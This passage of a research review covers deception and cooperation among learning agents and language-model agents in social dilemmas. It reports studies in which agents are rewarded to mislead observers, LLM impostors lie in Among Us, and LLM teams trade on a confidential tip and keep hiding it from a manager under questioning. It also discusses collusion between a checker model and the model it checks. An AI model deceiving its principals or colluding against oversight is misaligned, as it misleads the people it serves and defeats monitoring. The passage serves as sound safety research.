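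In a single round of the free-rider game, Alice does best to defect even if she believes Bob's promise. A promise matters if she reciprocates. Suppose g = 1.8, Bob promises to pay in before every round, and Alice pays in whenever she thinks the chance that he will keep his word is at least one half. She estimates that chance as

(promises kept + 1) / (promises made + 2)

Bob keeps his first eight promises, so her estimate rises to 0.9. He then starts breaking them. Each time, he earns 3.8 instead of 3.6, and she gets 1.8. Her estimate falls below one half after nine broken promises, and by then he has earned 1.8 more than he would have by staying honest. After that, she stops paying in and each of them earns 2 a round, which is 1.6 less than Bob would have earned by staying honest. Counting from his first broken promise, he is 0.2 ahead after ten rounds but behind after eleven.

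Bob therefore gains from lying if the game ends within ten rounds of the first lie, or if he can keep moving on to new partners who trust him and don't know his record.

### Paying others to act against their interests

Some training methods let agents influence each other more directly, by giving each other rewards. Chelărescu calls these methods social learning and reviews their risks without running experiments. In one design, an agent receives the environment's reward plus any reward other agents add in response to its actions. These added rewards have helped agents avoid exhausting a shared resource, but most of the studies used agents with identical or very similar policies. An agent that competes with the rest of the group could misuse the rewards.

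Chelărescu gives an example from the apple-picking game Harvest. An agent with an unlimited supply of rewards could give some to the others for leaving much of the environment unexplored, and keep most of the apples for itself.

This is deception only if the payments stop. Suppose Alice earns 1 for picking an apple, and Bob pays her 1.5 to stay away. If she considers only the current round's reward, her Q-value of 1.5 for staying away is correct as long as he keeps paying, so he is bribing her rather than deceiving her. If he stops, her estimate becomes false. With a learning rate of 0.05, she stays away for another eight rounds before the estimate falls below 1, and Bob gets those apples without paying.

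Subtracting the rewards that agents give from their own reward would limit such schemes. In a study by Lupu and Precup that Chelărescu reviews, gifts worked best under this rule. Bob would then lose 0.5 on each apple he got by giving a reward of 1.5, and could profit only by getting enough apples after he stopped giving rewards.

### A reward for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents to deceive through their actions alone. Their game, Rescue the General, resembles party games such as Werewolf in which players hide which team they are on. The main version has four blue players, one red and one green. The blue players know where a general is and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two players. Red tries to find and kill the general, and green collects points for harvesting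 trees. Only red can see the others' teams. The agents cannot talk, so the blue players must infer who is on their side from how others move and shoot.

Red and blue have opposite goals, so the game as a whole isn't a social dilemma. But the blue players need to cooperate without knowing whom they can trust.

Aitchison and colleagues gave red an extra reward for *Bayesian belief manipulation*, which means taking actions that should make an observer less likely to guess its role. For an action a, the reward is

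bonus = −log ρ, where ρ = π_true(a) / Σ P(z) × π_z(a)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a, and π_true(a) is the same probability for the agent's actual role. P(z) is the probability the observer currently assigns to role z, and the sum runs over all roles. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action should change the observer's belief in the true role. Red cannot see what others believe, so a separate network learns to predict it.

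Suppose a blue observer knows only the team sizes. Of the five other players, three are blue, one is green and one is red, so the observer gives each a 20% chance of being red. A red player would take a certain shot 60% of the time, a green player 20% and a blue player 10%. If the red player takes the shot, ρ is 0.6/0.22, or about 2.7, the observer's suspicion rises to 55% and the bonus is −1.0. Red and blue players would each walk to a tree 5% of the time, and a green player 50%. If the red player does this instead, ρ is 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36, suspicion falls to 7% and the bonus is +1.0.

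The study trained four populations with the bonus for red and four without it. By the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. The 95% confidence intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The paper also concludes that the deceptive agents left blue worse informed than it would have been with no observations, because a player who knew only the team sizes would score 0.659. This baseline is hard to reproduce. The paper's averages are geometric, and by that measure a blue player who was sure of its own role and guessed the others' roles from the team sizes would score about 0.45.

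These results also do not show whether blue's beliefs were miscalibrated. Blue assigns a lower probability to the true roles if it mistakes red for green, which would be an error in a consistent direction, but also if it simply becomes less certain, which would not.

Deception had little effect on the outcome. The paper reports scores instead of win rates. Red gets 10 points for killing the general, −10 if blue rescues them, and 5 if time runs out. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and only at the end of training. If no games had run out of time, these scores would mean red won about 14% of games instead of 6%. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents, but eventually reached the same outcome.

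Red learned to deceive only when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful to red than they expected or too difficult to learn from the game's own rewards. The second explanation seems plausible, because a misleading move benefits red only later and only through what another agent does, much as in the hidden-gifts task.

The green player did learn to hide its role without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pretend to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive blue's attacks. If so, green learned to deceive from task reward alone, though perhaps only because the researchers had rewarded red for imitating it. The evolved robots are a clearer case, but they developed their signals through selection, not reinforcement learning. There is therefore little evidence that jointly trained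 agents learn to deceive from task reward alone.

### Lies that didn't lower suspicion

Language models can state their beliefs, which makes deception easier to measure. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 language models from seven families play 8,718 games of Among Us. In this game, one or two impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, who can win by finishing their tasks or voting the impostors out. The models followed prompts and did not train on the game.

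When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the living players discuss what they saw in three rounds and then vote. Mirakhor asked each of them for the probability that each other player was an impostor, once before anyone had spoken and again just before the vote. The open-weight models also answered a yes-or-no question about each player, which gave a second measure of belief:

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

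These are the probabilities the model assigned to the two words as its next output. The benchmark uses the Brier score to compare crewmates' beliefs with the true roles. An impostor's deception score is the crewmates' average suspicion of it before the discussion minus their average suspicion afterwards. For example, if two crewmates' suspicions rise from 30% and 50% to 40% and 60%, the impostor's score is −0.1.

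When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative scores, from −0.005 to −0.167. On average, crewmates suspected the impostors more after talking to them. Impostors still won some games by killing crewmates and surviving. A single impostor won 6 to 8% of games, while two impostors against four crewmates won 54%.

Win rates are a weak measure of deception. In games between different models, crewmates' win-based ratings correlated at 0.81 with how accurately they identified impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with how much they lowered suspicion, and at 0.47 with a measure combining kills and survival.

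However, a negative score doesn't prove that the lies had no effect. Crewmates also heard truthful testimony from each other, and might have become even more suspicious if the impostor had said nothing. The setup also helped listeners, because the simulator checked claims about where players had been against its own records and flagged the lies it detected. Impostors were given ready-made alibis, but convincing others may be easier in settings where nobody can check.

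Mirakhor also tested calibration by sorting the forecasts into 15 ranges and comparing the average forecast in each range with how often the player was an impostor. In games between different models, the average gap was at most 0.018 for stated beliefs and 0.021 for the yes-or-no measure. This shows little systematic error, but a crewmate who knew only the share of impostors and gave every player that probability would also be close to calibrated, with an error that Mirakhor puts at about 0.022.

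The gaps were larger in games between copies of the same model, at 0.05 to 0.11 for stated beliefs and 0.22 to 0.42 for the yes-or-no measure. Mirakhor attributes this to the smaller samples, which had up to 9,000 forecasts per model. If 9,000 forecasts were spread evenly over 15 ranges, each range would have 600, and chance would usually produce gaps of only about 0.02. Small samples therefore probably don't explain the largest gaps.

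Training might still produce more convincing liars than the impostors in Mirakhor's benchmark, which relied only on their prompts. Aitchison and colleagues' red agents, by contrast, learned over millions of steps against the observers they had to fool.

### Groups and single agents

A group of agents can also deceive someone outside it. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a simulated job managing a company's investments. The models received a confidential tip about a merger, decided whether to trade, reported their reasons to a manager and then answered a direct question about what they had known. Each model did this alone and as a team of three, in which one agent passed on information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and wrote the report.

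Teams traded on the tip and kept hiding the reason under questioning in 62.2% of runs, compared with 31.0% for single agents. But nearly all of this difference comes from the decision to trade:

| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, hid the reason in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, kept hiding it when asked | 96.5% | 99.8% |

If teams had traded as rarely as single agents but otherwise behaved as they did, they would have kept up a deception in about 32% of runs. Teams broke the rules much more often than single agents, but were hardly more likely to lie afterwards. Part of the increase may come from the division of labour, since one agent's role was to pass on private information.

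Onyame and colleagues varied the instructions, the pressure on the agents and whether they worked alone, but they used the same models without further training. The gap between teams and single agents was largest, at 71 percentage points, when the instructions stressed ethics but the agents faced a threat to the organisation's survival. With ruthless instructions and the same threat, the gap was 19 points.

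The researchers used training only to reduce deception. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty reduced the teams' rate of persistent deception from 62% to 30%. A further stage, in which a smaller model trained for honesty guided each model's own responses, reduced it to 15%. These are rates of attempted deception, because an automated judge classified the agents' reports but nobody measured what a manager would have believed.

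### How listeners adapt

Listeners who discover that promises are false can stop believing them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. Afterwards, they rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5.

In the public-goods game, agents running GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 broke 97 to 100% of their announcements in the first round but 1 to 10% near the end. Trust among the Claude agents rose from 1.00 to 4.19. Llama 4 Maverick agents kept breaking 83 to 91% of their announcements. The agents didn't train between rounds, so any adaptation came from reading the record of earlier play.

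In another game, agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements, yet their trust stayed close to 1, and they earned exactly what agents get when everyone orders the expensive meal. Their false announcements apparently fooled nobody and brought no benefit. Llama agents broke 98% of theirs by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Despite the broken announcements, neither case seems to be deception as defined here.

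Groups that mixed different models adapted less well. Some models treated announcements as binding while others ignored their own, and the resulting payoff differences lasted from the first round to the tenth.

Reputation can reduce the payoff from lying if new partners can see an agent's record. Among Orzan and colleagues' learners, reputation depended on actions, so an agent couldn't improve its standing just by making promises. But Bob's eight kept promises show how an agent can build a good record and then exploit it. Chelărescu raises the same concern about agents that cooperate only to gain trust, and suggests future research on letting agents refuse rewards from givers with a bad reputation.

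If listeners cannot tell who is honest, they may stop listening to anyone. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that neither reduce the sender's payoff nor commit the sender to anything. Suppose half of the agents Alice meets intend to pay into the pool and promise to do so. She pays in only if she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that her partner will. If half of the defectors also promise to pay in, a promise is true 67% of the time, and she still pays in. If all of the defectors promise, it is true only 50% of the time, which is what she would have assumed without any message, so she ignores promises and keeps her money.

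Every defector has a reason to make the promise, since being believed adds 1.8 to its payoff. When they all make it, they destroy the trust that made lying worthwhile, and honest agents can no longer use promises to arrange cooperation. At that point, Alice's beliefs are perfectly calibrated. If her defection leads honest agents to defect too, her distrust will appear even more justified.

A speaker can prevent this by committing publicly to a rule for what it will say. Li and colleagues study such commitments with the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer. Suppose one student in three is strong, and the employer hires a student only if that student is at least 50% likely to be strong. A professor who is free to say anything would recommend everyone, so the employer would learn nothing and hire nobody. If the professor commits to recommending every strong student and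 half of the weak ones, the employer hires everyone the professor recommends, which is two thirds of the students. The employer knows that only half of them are strong, so the professor has influenced the decision without creating a false belief. Li and colleagues suggest that long-term interaction can work similarly to a formal commitment, because each side learns the other's strategy.

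## Expectations that language models bring from pretraining

A language model is pretrained on text about bargains, betrayals and prisoner's dilemmas, so it can predict how an unfamiliar partner will behave before the first round. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a model that already has expectations, whereas a tabular Q-learner starts from initial values its programmer chose. Most of the evidence about these expectations comes from experiments that prompt models after their training is finished. A few studies train language models on dilemmas, but their main results concern how the models play rather than what they believe.

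Training after pretraining also shapes these expectations. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. In a public-goods game where the models could see the previous forty rounds, they contributed about 58% of the time after pretraining, 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after the final stage. Across six games, showing the models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point after pretraining, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage.

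Later training may have taught the models to expect less of their partners, or to react more strongly to the same expectation. The pretrained models' contributions also changed little when the payoffs did, so some of their cooperation may come from insensitivity to incentives rather than from trust.

First moves depend most heavily on prior expectations, because there is no history to learn from. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models in several dilemmas. In two of the games, all but the Gemini models free-rode or undercut others in 50 to 100% of first rounds, even though later partners would see their record. But if defecting earns more whatever the partner does, a first move is poor evidence of what the model expects the partner to do.

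### Stated, actual and implied expectations

Suppose a language model plays Alice in a Stag Hunt with Bob. If both hunt, each gets 4. A player who hunts alone gets 0, and a player who stays out gets 3 whatever the other does. Alice says there is an 80% chance that Bob will hunt, which gives hunting an expected payoff of 3.2, but she stays out. If she maximizes her expected payoff, her choice implies that she puts the chance below 75%. Bob actually hunts in 90% of such rounds, so her stated expectation is 10 percentage points too low and her implied expectation is more than 15 percentage points too low.

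A researcher can narrow down Alice's implied expectation that Bob will hunt by changing the safe payoff. If she hunts when staying out pays 2 but not when it pays 2.4, her implied expectation lies between 50% and 60%. This assumes that she doesn't mind risk, which the researcher can check by replacing Bob with a coin of known odds and seeing where she switches.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) develops two tests of whether a model's decisions match its stated forecasts, without assumptions about the model's preferences. Both tests collect the forecast and the decision in separate contexts, so that neither affects the other. The first checks whether the decision helps predict the outcome once the forecast is known. Suppose that, among rounds where Alice gives an 80% chance that Bob will hunt, Bob hunts more often when Alice hunts than when she stays out.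 Alice's decisions then reflect information that her forecasts leave out. The second test checks whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. On medical diagnosis tasks, models' decisions revealed information missing from their forecasts, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

Measuring agreement between forecast and choice also requires a chance baseline, because a random choice between two actions is often the best reply by luck. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) subtracts this baseline in card and board games with hidden information. Agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model and 17 above for a Mistral model, but 4 points below chance for OLMo.

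A model's internal activations may also contain more accurate information than its answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that probes of these activations recovered hidden facts about games more accurately than the models' answers did in four of five tests. Playing the best reply to the probe's reading would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. So better forecasts alone wouldn't fix these models' play.

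In a prisoner's dilemma, a model's own moves can produce evidence that misleads it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of thirty rounds against five fixed strategies. The model saw only the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured the probability it gave to each possible opponent type and to its own defection. The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its intended action did.

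The model often mistook tit-for-tat for a player who always defects. When the model defects for long enough, tit-for-tat defects too, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent. The mistaken belief fits all the visible evidence, and it leads the model to keep defecting, so the model doesn't discover its mistake. Cooperating once would reveal it, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round. Ambiguous evidence doesn't explain every mistake, though. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and abandoned it.

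### Reputation, faces and the last round

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, recorded both expectations and choices over a repeated dilemma. They compared three older models without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). Each game lasted 20 rounds and paid 5 each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 7 and a lone cooperator got 2.

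The model played against scripted partners that were either generous, always rewarding cooperation and sometimes forgiving defection, or extortionate. Before the game, the model was told that its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round it saw a picture of the partner's face, with expressions that were cooperative, competitive or neutral. Cooperative expressions were happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after the partner exploited the model, and competitive expressions were the reverse. Each older model played 39 games in each of the 18 combinations of reputation, script and expression, and each reasoning model played 10.

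Before each new round, the models rated how likely the partner was to cooperate on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the reasoning models' average ratings before the last round with generous partners, and how many of ten games these models cooperated in.

| Partner's reputation and face | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reputation, cooperative face | 0.98, 10 of 10 | 1.00, 10 of 10 | 0.88, 0 of 10 |
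| Good reputation, competitive face | 0.86, 10 of 10 | 0.89, 8 of 10 | 0.48, 0 of 10 |
| Bad reputation, cooperative face | 0.89, 10 of 10 | 0.81, 5 of 10 | 0.20, 0 of 10 |
| Bad reputation, competitive face | 0.77, 10 of 10 | 0.25, 0 of 10 | 0.16, 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.2 rates cooperation at 0.88 and then defects every time, which is consistent if the rating is a probability. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 2 = 4.64, and defecting has one of 0.88 × 7 + 0.12 × 3 = 6.52. Defecting is also better at a rating of 0.16, by 3.64 to 2.48. Because there are no later rounds to protect, defection is the best choice whatever GPT-5.2 expects, so its choice doesn't show what it expects. Claude 4.6 gave up about 2 points by cooperating. A forecast can't explain that choice, but a preference for cooperating or a habit of reciprocating could.

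de Melo and colleagues compare the ratings with the models' own choices, not with what the partners did, so they don't measure calibration. The scripts allow a rough check. Claude 4.6 seems to have cooperated steadily with generous partners, who would then almost certainly cooperate again. Its ratings of 0.77 to 0.98 were therefore somewhat too low, and most so for partners with a bad reputation and a competitive face. A label from before the game still lowered its expectations after 19 rounds of evidence. GPT-5.2's much lower ratings are harder to judge, because it may have defected earlier or assumed that its partner would also defect in the last round.

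The older models' choices largely followed their expectations. For the reasoning models, however, a partner's face clearly affected what they expected but had no significant overall effect on what they did. These models relied mostly on the partner's behaviour, cooperating in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

The two generations also differed in a harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often explaining that they were matching the partner, while the reasoning models always cooperated. An older model's choices therefore may not reveal what it expects, since it often failed to cooperate even when cooperating was best under any expectation. The generations differ in training data and size as well as reasoning, so reasoning may not be the cause. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025)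 also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games, so reasoning doesn't reliably increase cooperation.

Past behaviour can also affect choices without changing any relevant forecast. Liu and colleagues told models that a public-goods round was the last, so a self-interested player would do best to withhold its contribution. Showing the models records of earlier rounds still lowered contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, though the effect varied widely between model families. The models seem to have been responding to how others had treated them rather than predicting what others would do next.

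### Misjudging the stock or misjudging the others

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether language models can manage a common-pool resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a setup in which five agents running the same model privately choose how much to harvest each month. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules of a version without discussion between rounds. The pool starts each round with up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the pool is empty in the third round.

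An agent's harvest of 12 could have any of three causes. The agent might wrongly think the pool grows by a factor of 2.5. It might know the growth rate but wrongly think the other four agents will take only 9.5 each. Or it might know both the growth rate and how much the others will take, and still take more than its share.

Most of the original GovSim groups failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of those failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting, and cites later work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences did better. GovSim can give each agent a hint about what would happen if everyone harvested as much as that agent plans to. The hint supplies both the arithmetic and an assumption about how much the others will harvest, so an improvement would not show which error it corrected.

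*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) told agents the sustainable quota of a simulated fishery. At every stage of training, the agents requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota, and the stock never collapsed. Knowing the quota seems to have been enough to prevent collapse, but the study had no comparison group that wasn't told the quota.

In Liu and colleagues' resource game, the payoff depends only on the current round's harvests, so agents cannot misjudge regrowth. Yet the models held back less often as training progressed, from 65% of the time after pretraining to about 31% after fine-tuning and 23% after the final stage. Across the three stages, restraint was about 15 percentage points higher when the models were told that another round was 99% likely than when they were told that the current round was the last.

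Agents may also find a solution and reject it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote rules as short programs and voted on them. In scenarios with barely enough fish for everyone, or too few, the agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules that removed members, and then voted them down. Extended reasoning helped only partly. The agents had already found a remedy, so their votes could reflect doubt that others would comply, self-interest or reluctance to remove anyone.

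The early collapses thus seem to come mainly from misjudging the consequences of harvesting, while the later failures have more to do with the other agents. This division is uncertain because none of these studies reports forecasts of regrowth separately from forecasts of other agents' harvests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) partly separates the two by first calculating whether sustained use of a shared energy supply was feasible and then treating overuse as a coordination failure.

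### Training language models on dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models in self-play with multi-agent GRPO. This method reinforces actions that led to a higher return than the average of other games played from the same starting conditions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they removed the game's name and relabelled the actions A and B to make it harder for models to rely on memorized advice. All the models started with higher rewards than mutual defection gives, but drifted to defection as they trained.

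The models also became greedy in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents divide coins. In each round, one agent privately values a coin at 10 and the other at 1. They exchange messages and then make proposals, and both do best over time if the coins go to whoever values them more. Models trained with GRPO told each other honestly what they had, and then each asked for all the coins. They earned 27.5 a round, compared with 49.9 for models trained to maximize their joint reward. But when the cooperative models played against the greedy ones, the cooperative models earned 17.5 and the greedy ones earned 50.6.

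The greedy models' messages suggest that training can remove cooperation without making agents deceive or misunderstand each other. But deception did appear when Piche and colleagues trained a model on task reward alone against GPT-OSS-120B, which was held fixed. The trained model sometimes misstated which of them valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim.

To preserve cooperation, the researchers used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the baseline. If A(t) is Alice's advantage in round t and B(t) is Bob's, the method replaces A(t) with

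A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) × A(k)

The sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose β × γ is 0.5 and one of Alice's actions gives Bob an advantage of 1. If her discounted sum of past advantages is 2, the extra term is +1 and training reinforces the action. If the sum is −2, the term is −1 and training discourages it. Alice therefore learns to help Bob when the game has been going well for her and to stop when it has not.

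Some training games used earlier versions of the agent as partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full method earned 2.96 a round, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. Removing the earlier versions had the largest effect in a negotiation game without messages, where rewards fell from 111 to 83, close to the greedy level.

The trained agents coped fairly well with unfamiliar partners. In Trust-and-Split, they lost slightly to greedy agents (26.2 to 30.0) and partly exploited unconditional cooperators (44.9 to 37.1). A new agent learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen copy of a trained agent. However, two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that agents can steer learning partners into being exploited in some games and into coordination in others.

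Shared rewards don't guarantee cooperation in new settings either. Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams whose members all received credit for the collective result. The training included no social dilemmas, but they used them to test groups of eight agents at successive points in training. In a Stag Hunt that required six hunters, the share of agents choosing to hunt fell from 98% to 56% over the course of training. The agents' reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often and focused on uncertainty about the others, but openly self-interested language did not increase.

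That growing caution looks like a change in belief, but it may not be an error. By the end of training, groups assembled enough hunters in only about half of the rounds, so an agent that doubted enough others would hunt was often right. The same doubt would be miscalibrated in a group of willing hunters.

### A before-and-after test

None of these training studies reports the accuracy of the models' forecasts before and after training as a main result. A direct test could start from one open model and train it in three ways. One set of runs would use copies of the model as partners. Another would use copies in half of the games and varied fixed strategies in the rest, the mixture that led Weis and colleagues' smaller agents to infer partners' behaviour during play. A control set would train on the harmony game, to show how reinforcement learning affects stated probabilities when there is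 no temptation to defect. At least eight runs of each would be sensible, given how differently Piche and colleagues' runs ended.

Researchers should test each run at several points. In Zarov and colleagues' public-goods game without punishment, average contributions were 49% early in training, 81% at their peak, 31% after a collapse and 51% at the end. Researchers who compared only the first and last figures would have seen a rise of just two percentage points.

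The test partners should use strategies that no model encountered in training, such as tit-for-tat or cooperating 70% of the time. Researchers know exactly how likely these partners are to cooperate after any history. A language model from another developer would be a more realistic partner to add, but researchers would have to estimate its probability of cooperating by sampling its move many times from the same history.

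Every version of the model would forecast the partner's next move before round one, after rounds one, five and twenty, and before a final round. All versions should see the same recorded histories, because otherwise a model that defects more would also create more evidence of defection for itself. In separate contexts, each version would choose whether to hunt as the payoff for the safe option varies, both when the outcome depends on the partner and when it depends on a coin with known odds. The forecasts would give a stated expectation and the choices an implied one, and both could be compared with the true probability.

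Suppose the partner is a tit-for-tat player who has just seen the model cooperate, and so is certain to cooperate next. Before training, the stated expectation is 90% and the implied one 85%. After training with copies that defect, several results are possible:

- If both fall to 30%, the model has carried over its pessimism from partners who deserved it to one who does not.
- If only the implied expectation falls, researchers who relied on the model's answers would miss the change.
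- If neither falls but the model now defects in the prisoner's dilemma, training has changed how it uses its forecasts and not the forecasts themselves.

Training with varied partners should reduce the first kind of error, especially after several rounds of evidence. Forecasts made before round one should be interpreted differently, because the best forecast without any history is the average cooperation rate of the test partners, which depends on the partners the researchers chose.

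## When miscalibration is a risk and when it is a benefit

People could draw three conclusions from the evidence so far. The first is that developers should leave useful errors alone. For example, when Banchio and Mantegazza's learners received feedback that corrected their estimates, each learner's earnings fell from about 3.5 a round to about 2.1. The second is that even a helpful error is a hazard, because it may lead the agent to behave badly in a new situation. The third is that agents don't have to give up accuracy to cooperate, because accurate agents can cooperate through retaliation, reputation, binding agreements and other means.

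Four tests help decide between these positions: who gains from the cooperation, whether it lasts with a new partner, whether it survives correction or doubt, and whether the same miscalibration can also cause conflict. Most of the evidence is game theory and argument, and none comes from experiments that measured the beliefs of trained agents.

### Cooperation without error

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) surveys ways for self-interested agents to cooperate. The best-known is repeated play. In the free-rider game with g = 1.8, suppose Bob cooperates until Alice defects and then defects forever. Alice then gains 0.2 once by defecting and loses 1.6 in every later round. So cooperating is better for her if her discount factor is above 0.11, and she needs no false belief to see this.

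Agents can also make their cooperation conditional. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund gets 2 units of value from every dollar either one spends on global warming. It gets 3 units from every dollar it spends cleaning up its own town, and presumably nothing from a dollar spent on the other's town. If both clean up their own towns, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. But if only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The funds can solve it with climate donations that take effect only if the other fund donates too. They can then cooperate even if each knows that the other would prefer to spend its money on its own town.

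A program's code can include such a condition. One simple program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its partner's program and copies the partner's action. When two copies of this program play each other, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the simulation eventually ends. The last level cooperates and every level above it copies that action, so both copies always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 1% of the time, which lowers its average payoff by only 0.002 a round in the free-rider game with g = 1.8.

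These methods have limits. Some games happen only once, and in repeated games accurate agents can get stuck defecting, because always defecting is a best reply to a partner who always defects. Reputation can also fail abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld report experiments with a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the set of players who could sustain cooperation went suddenly from everyone to no one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that programs that read each other's code had yet to find practical uses.

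It is also unclear whether selection would preserve accurate agents that are willing to cooperate. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) find that purely selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. If selection acts on long-run payoffs, it favours learning rules that also give weight to the partner's payoff. Agents with such rules cooperate because they value the partner's payoff, so they don't need miscalibrated beliefs to cooperate.

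*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a pressure in the other direction. In its model, AI makes promises of cooperation credible, so people who want to cooperate if others do can cooperate where they would otherwise defect. Selection then works against this preference, and as the people who hold it become rarer, demand for the AI falls.

### Who gains

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simple market, the payoffs imply that customers buy 2.5 units at a price of 0.5 but only 1 unit at a price of 2. An error that keeps the price at 2 raises the firms' joint profit by 0.75, from 1.25 to 2. Customers lose at least twice that amount, because those who still buy pay 1.5 more in total and the others stop buying. In the free-rider game with g = 1.8, a similar error can raise the two players' combined payoff by up to 3.2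 per round without harming anyone outside the game.

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their main real-world case is the German petrol market, where stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 9% in areas with more than one station and by 28% in areas with exactly two. They consider this strong evidence of collusion, but we can't tell from margins whether the algorithms punished price cuts, made correlated errors or did something else.

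Some safety methods also depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other, such as having one model check another's work. If a false estimate led the checker to cooperate with the model it was checking, the error would be dangerous even though both models gained.

Cooperation based on accurate beliefs is no safer by this test, since firms can also run a cartel through retaliation and contracts. Collusion based on errors may even be easier for a regulator to deal with. An auctioneer can end collusion that rests on wrong estimates by telling bidders what their other bids would have earned, whereas firms that collude by threatening each other have no such error to correct.

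### A new partner

In a single round of the free-rider game, cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by 2 − g whatever Bob does. An error that makes her cooperate can therefore benefit her only if Bob's cooperation is linked to hers, because he learns from her behaviour, remembers her last move or makes the same mistake. A new partner's cooperation may not be linked to hers. If the partner always defects, Alice loses 0.2 a round when g = 1.8 and 0.8 when g = 1.2. The larger loss is 40% of what she would have earned by defecting.

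Accurate agents can fail this test too, because their beliefs may be accurate only about the partners they trained with. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent could develop "catastrophic overconfidence" if its training partners used too narrow a range of tactics. They recommend testing agents with diverse partners. This needn't reduce cooperation, since varied opponents led Weis and colleagues' agents to cooperate.

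The main difference is how quickly an agent can limit its losses. An agent that stops cooperating after the first defection loses 2 − g once, while one that always expects its partner to match its choice, and never revises that belief, loses 2 − g in every round.

### Doubting a correct belief

Even cooperation that rests on a correct belief can still collapse if agents don't trust the belief. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies this in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player values an outcome at its own payoff plus α times its partner's payoff, so α measures altruism. Players know their own α but not their partner's.

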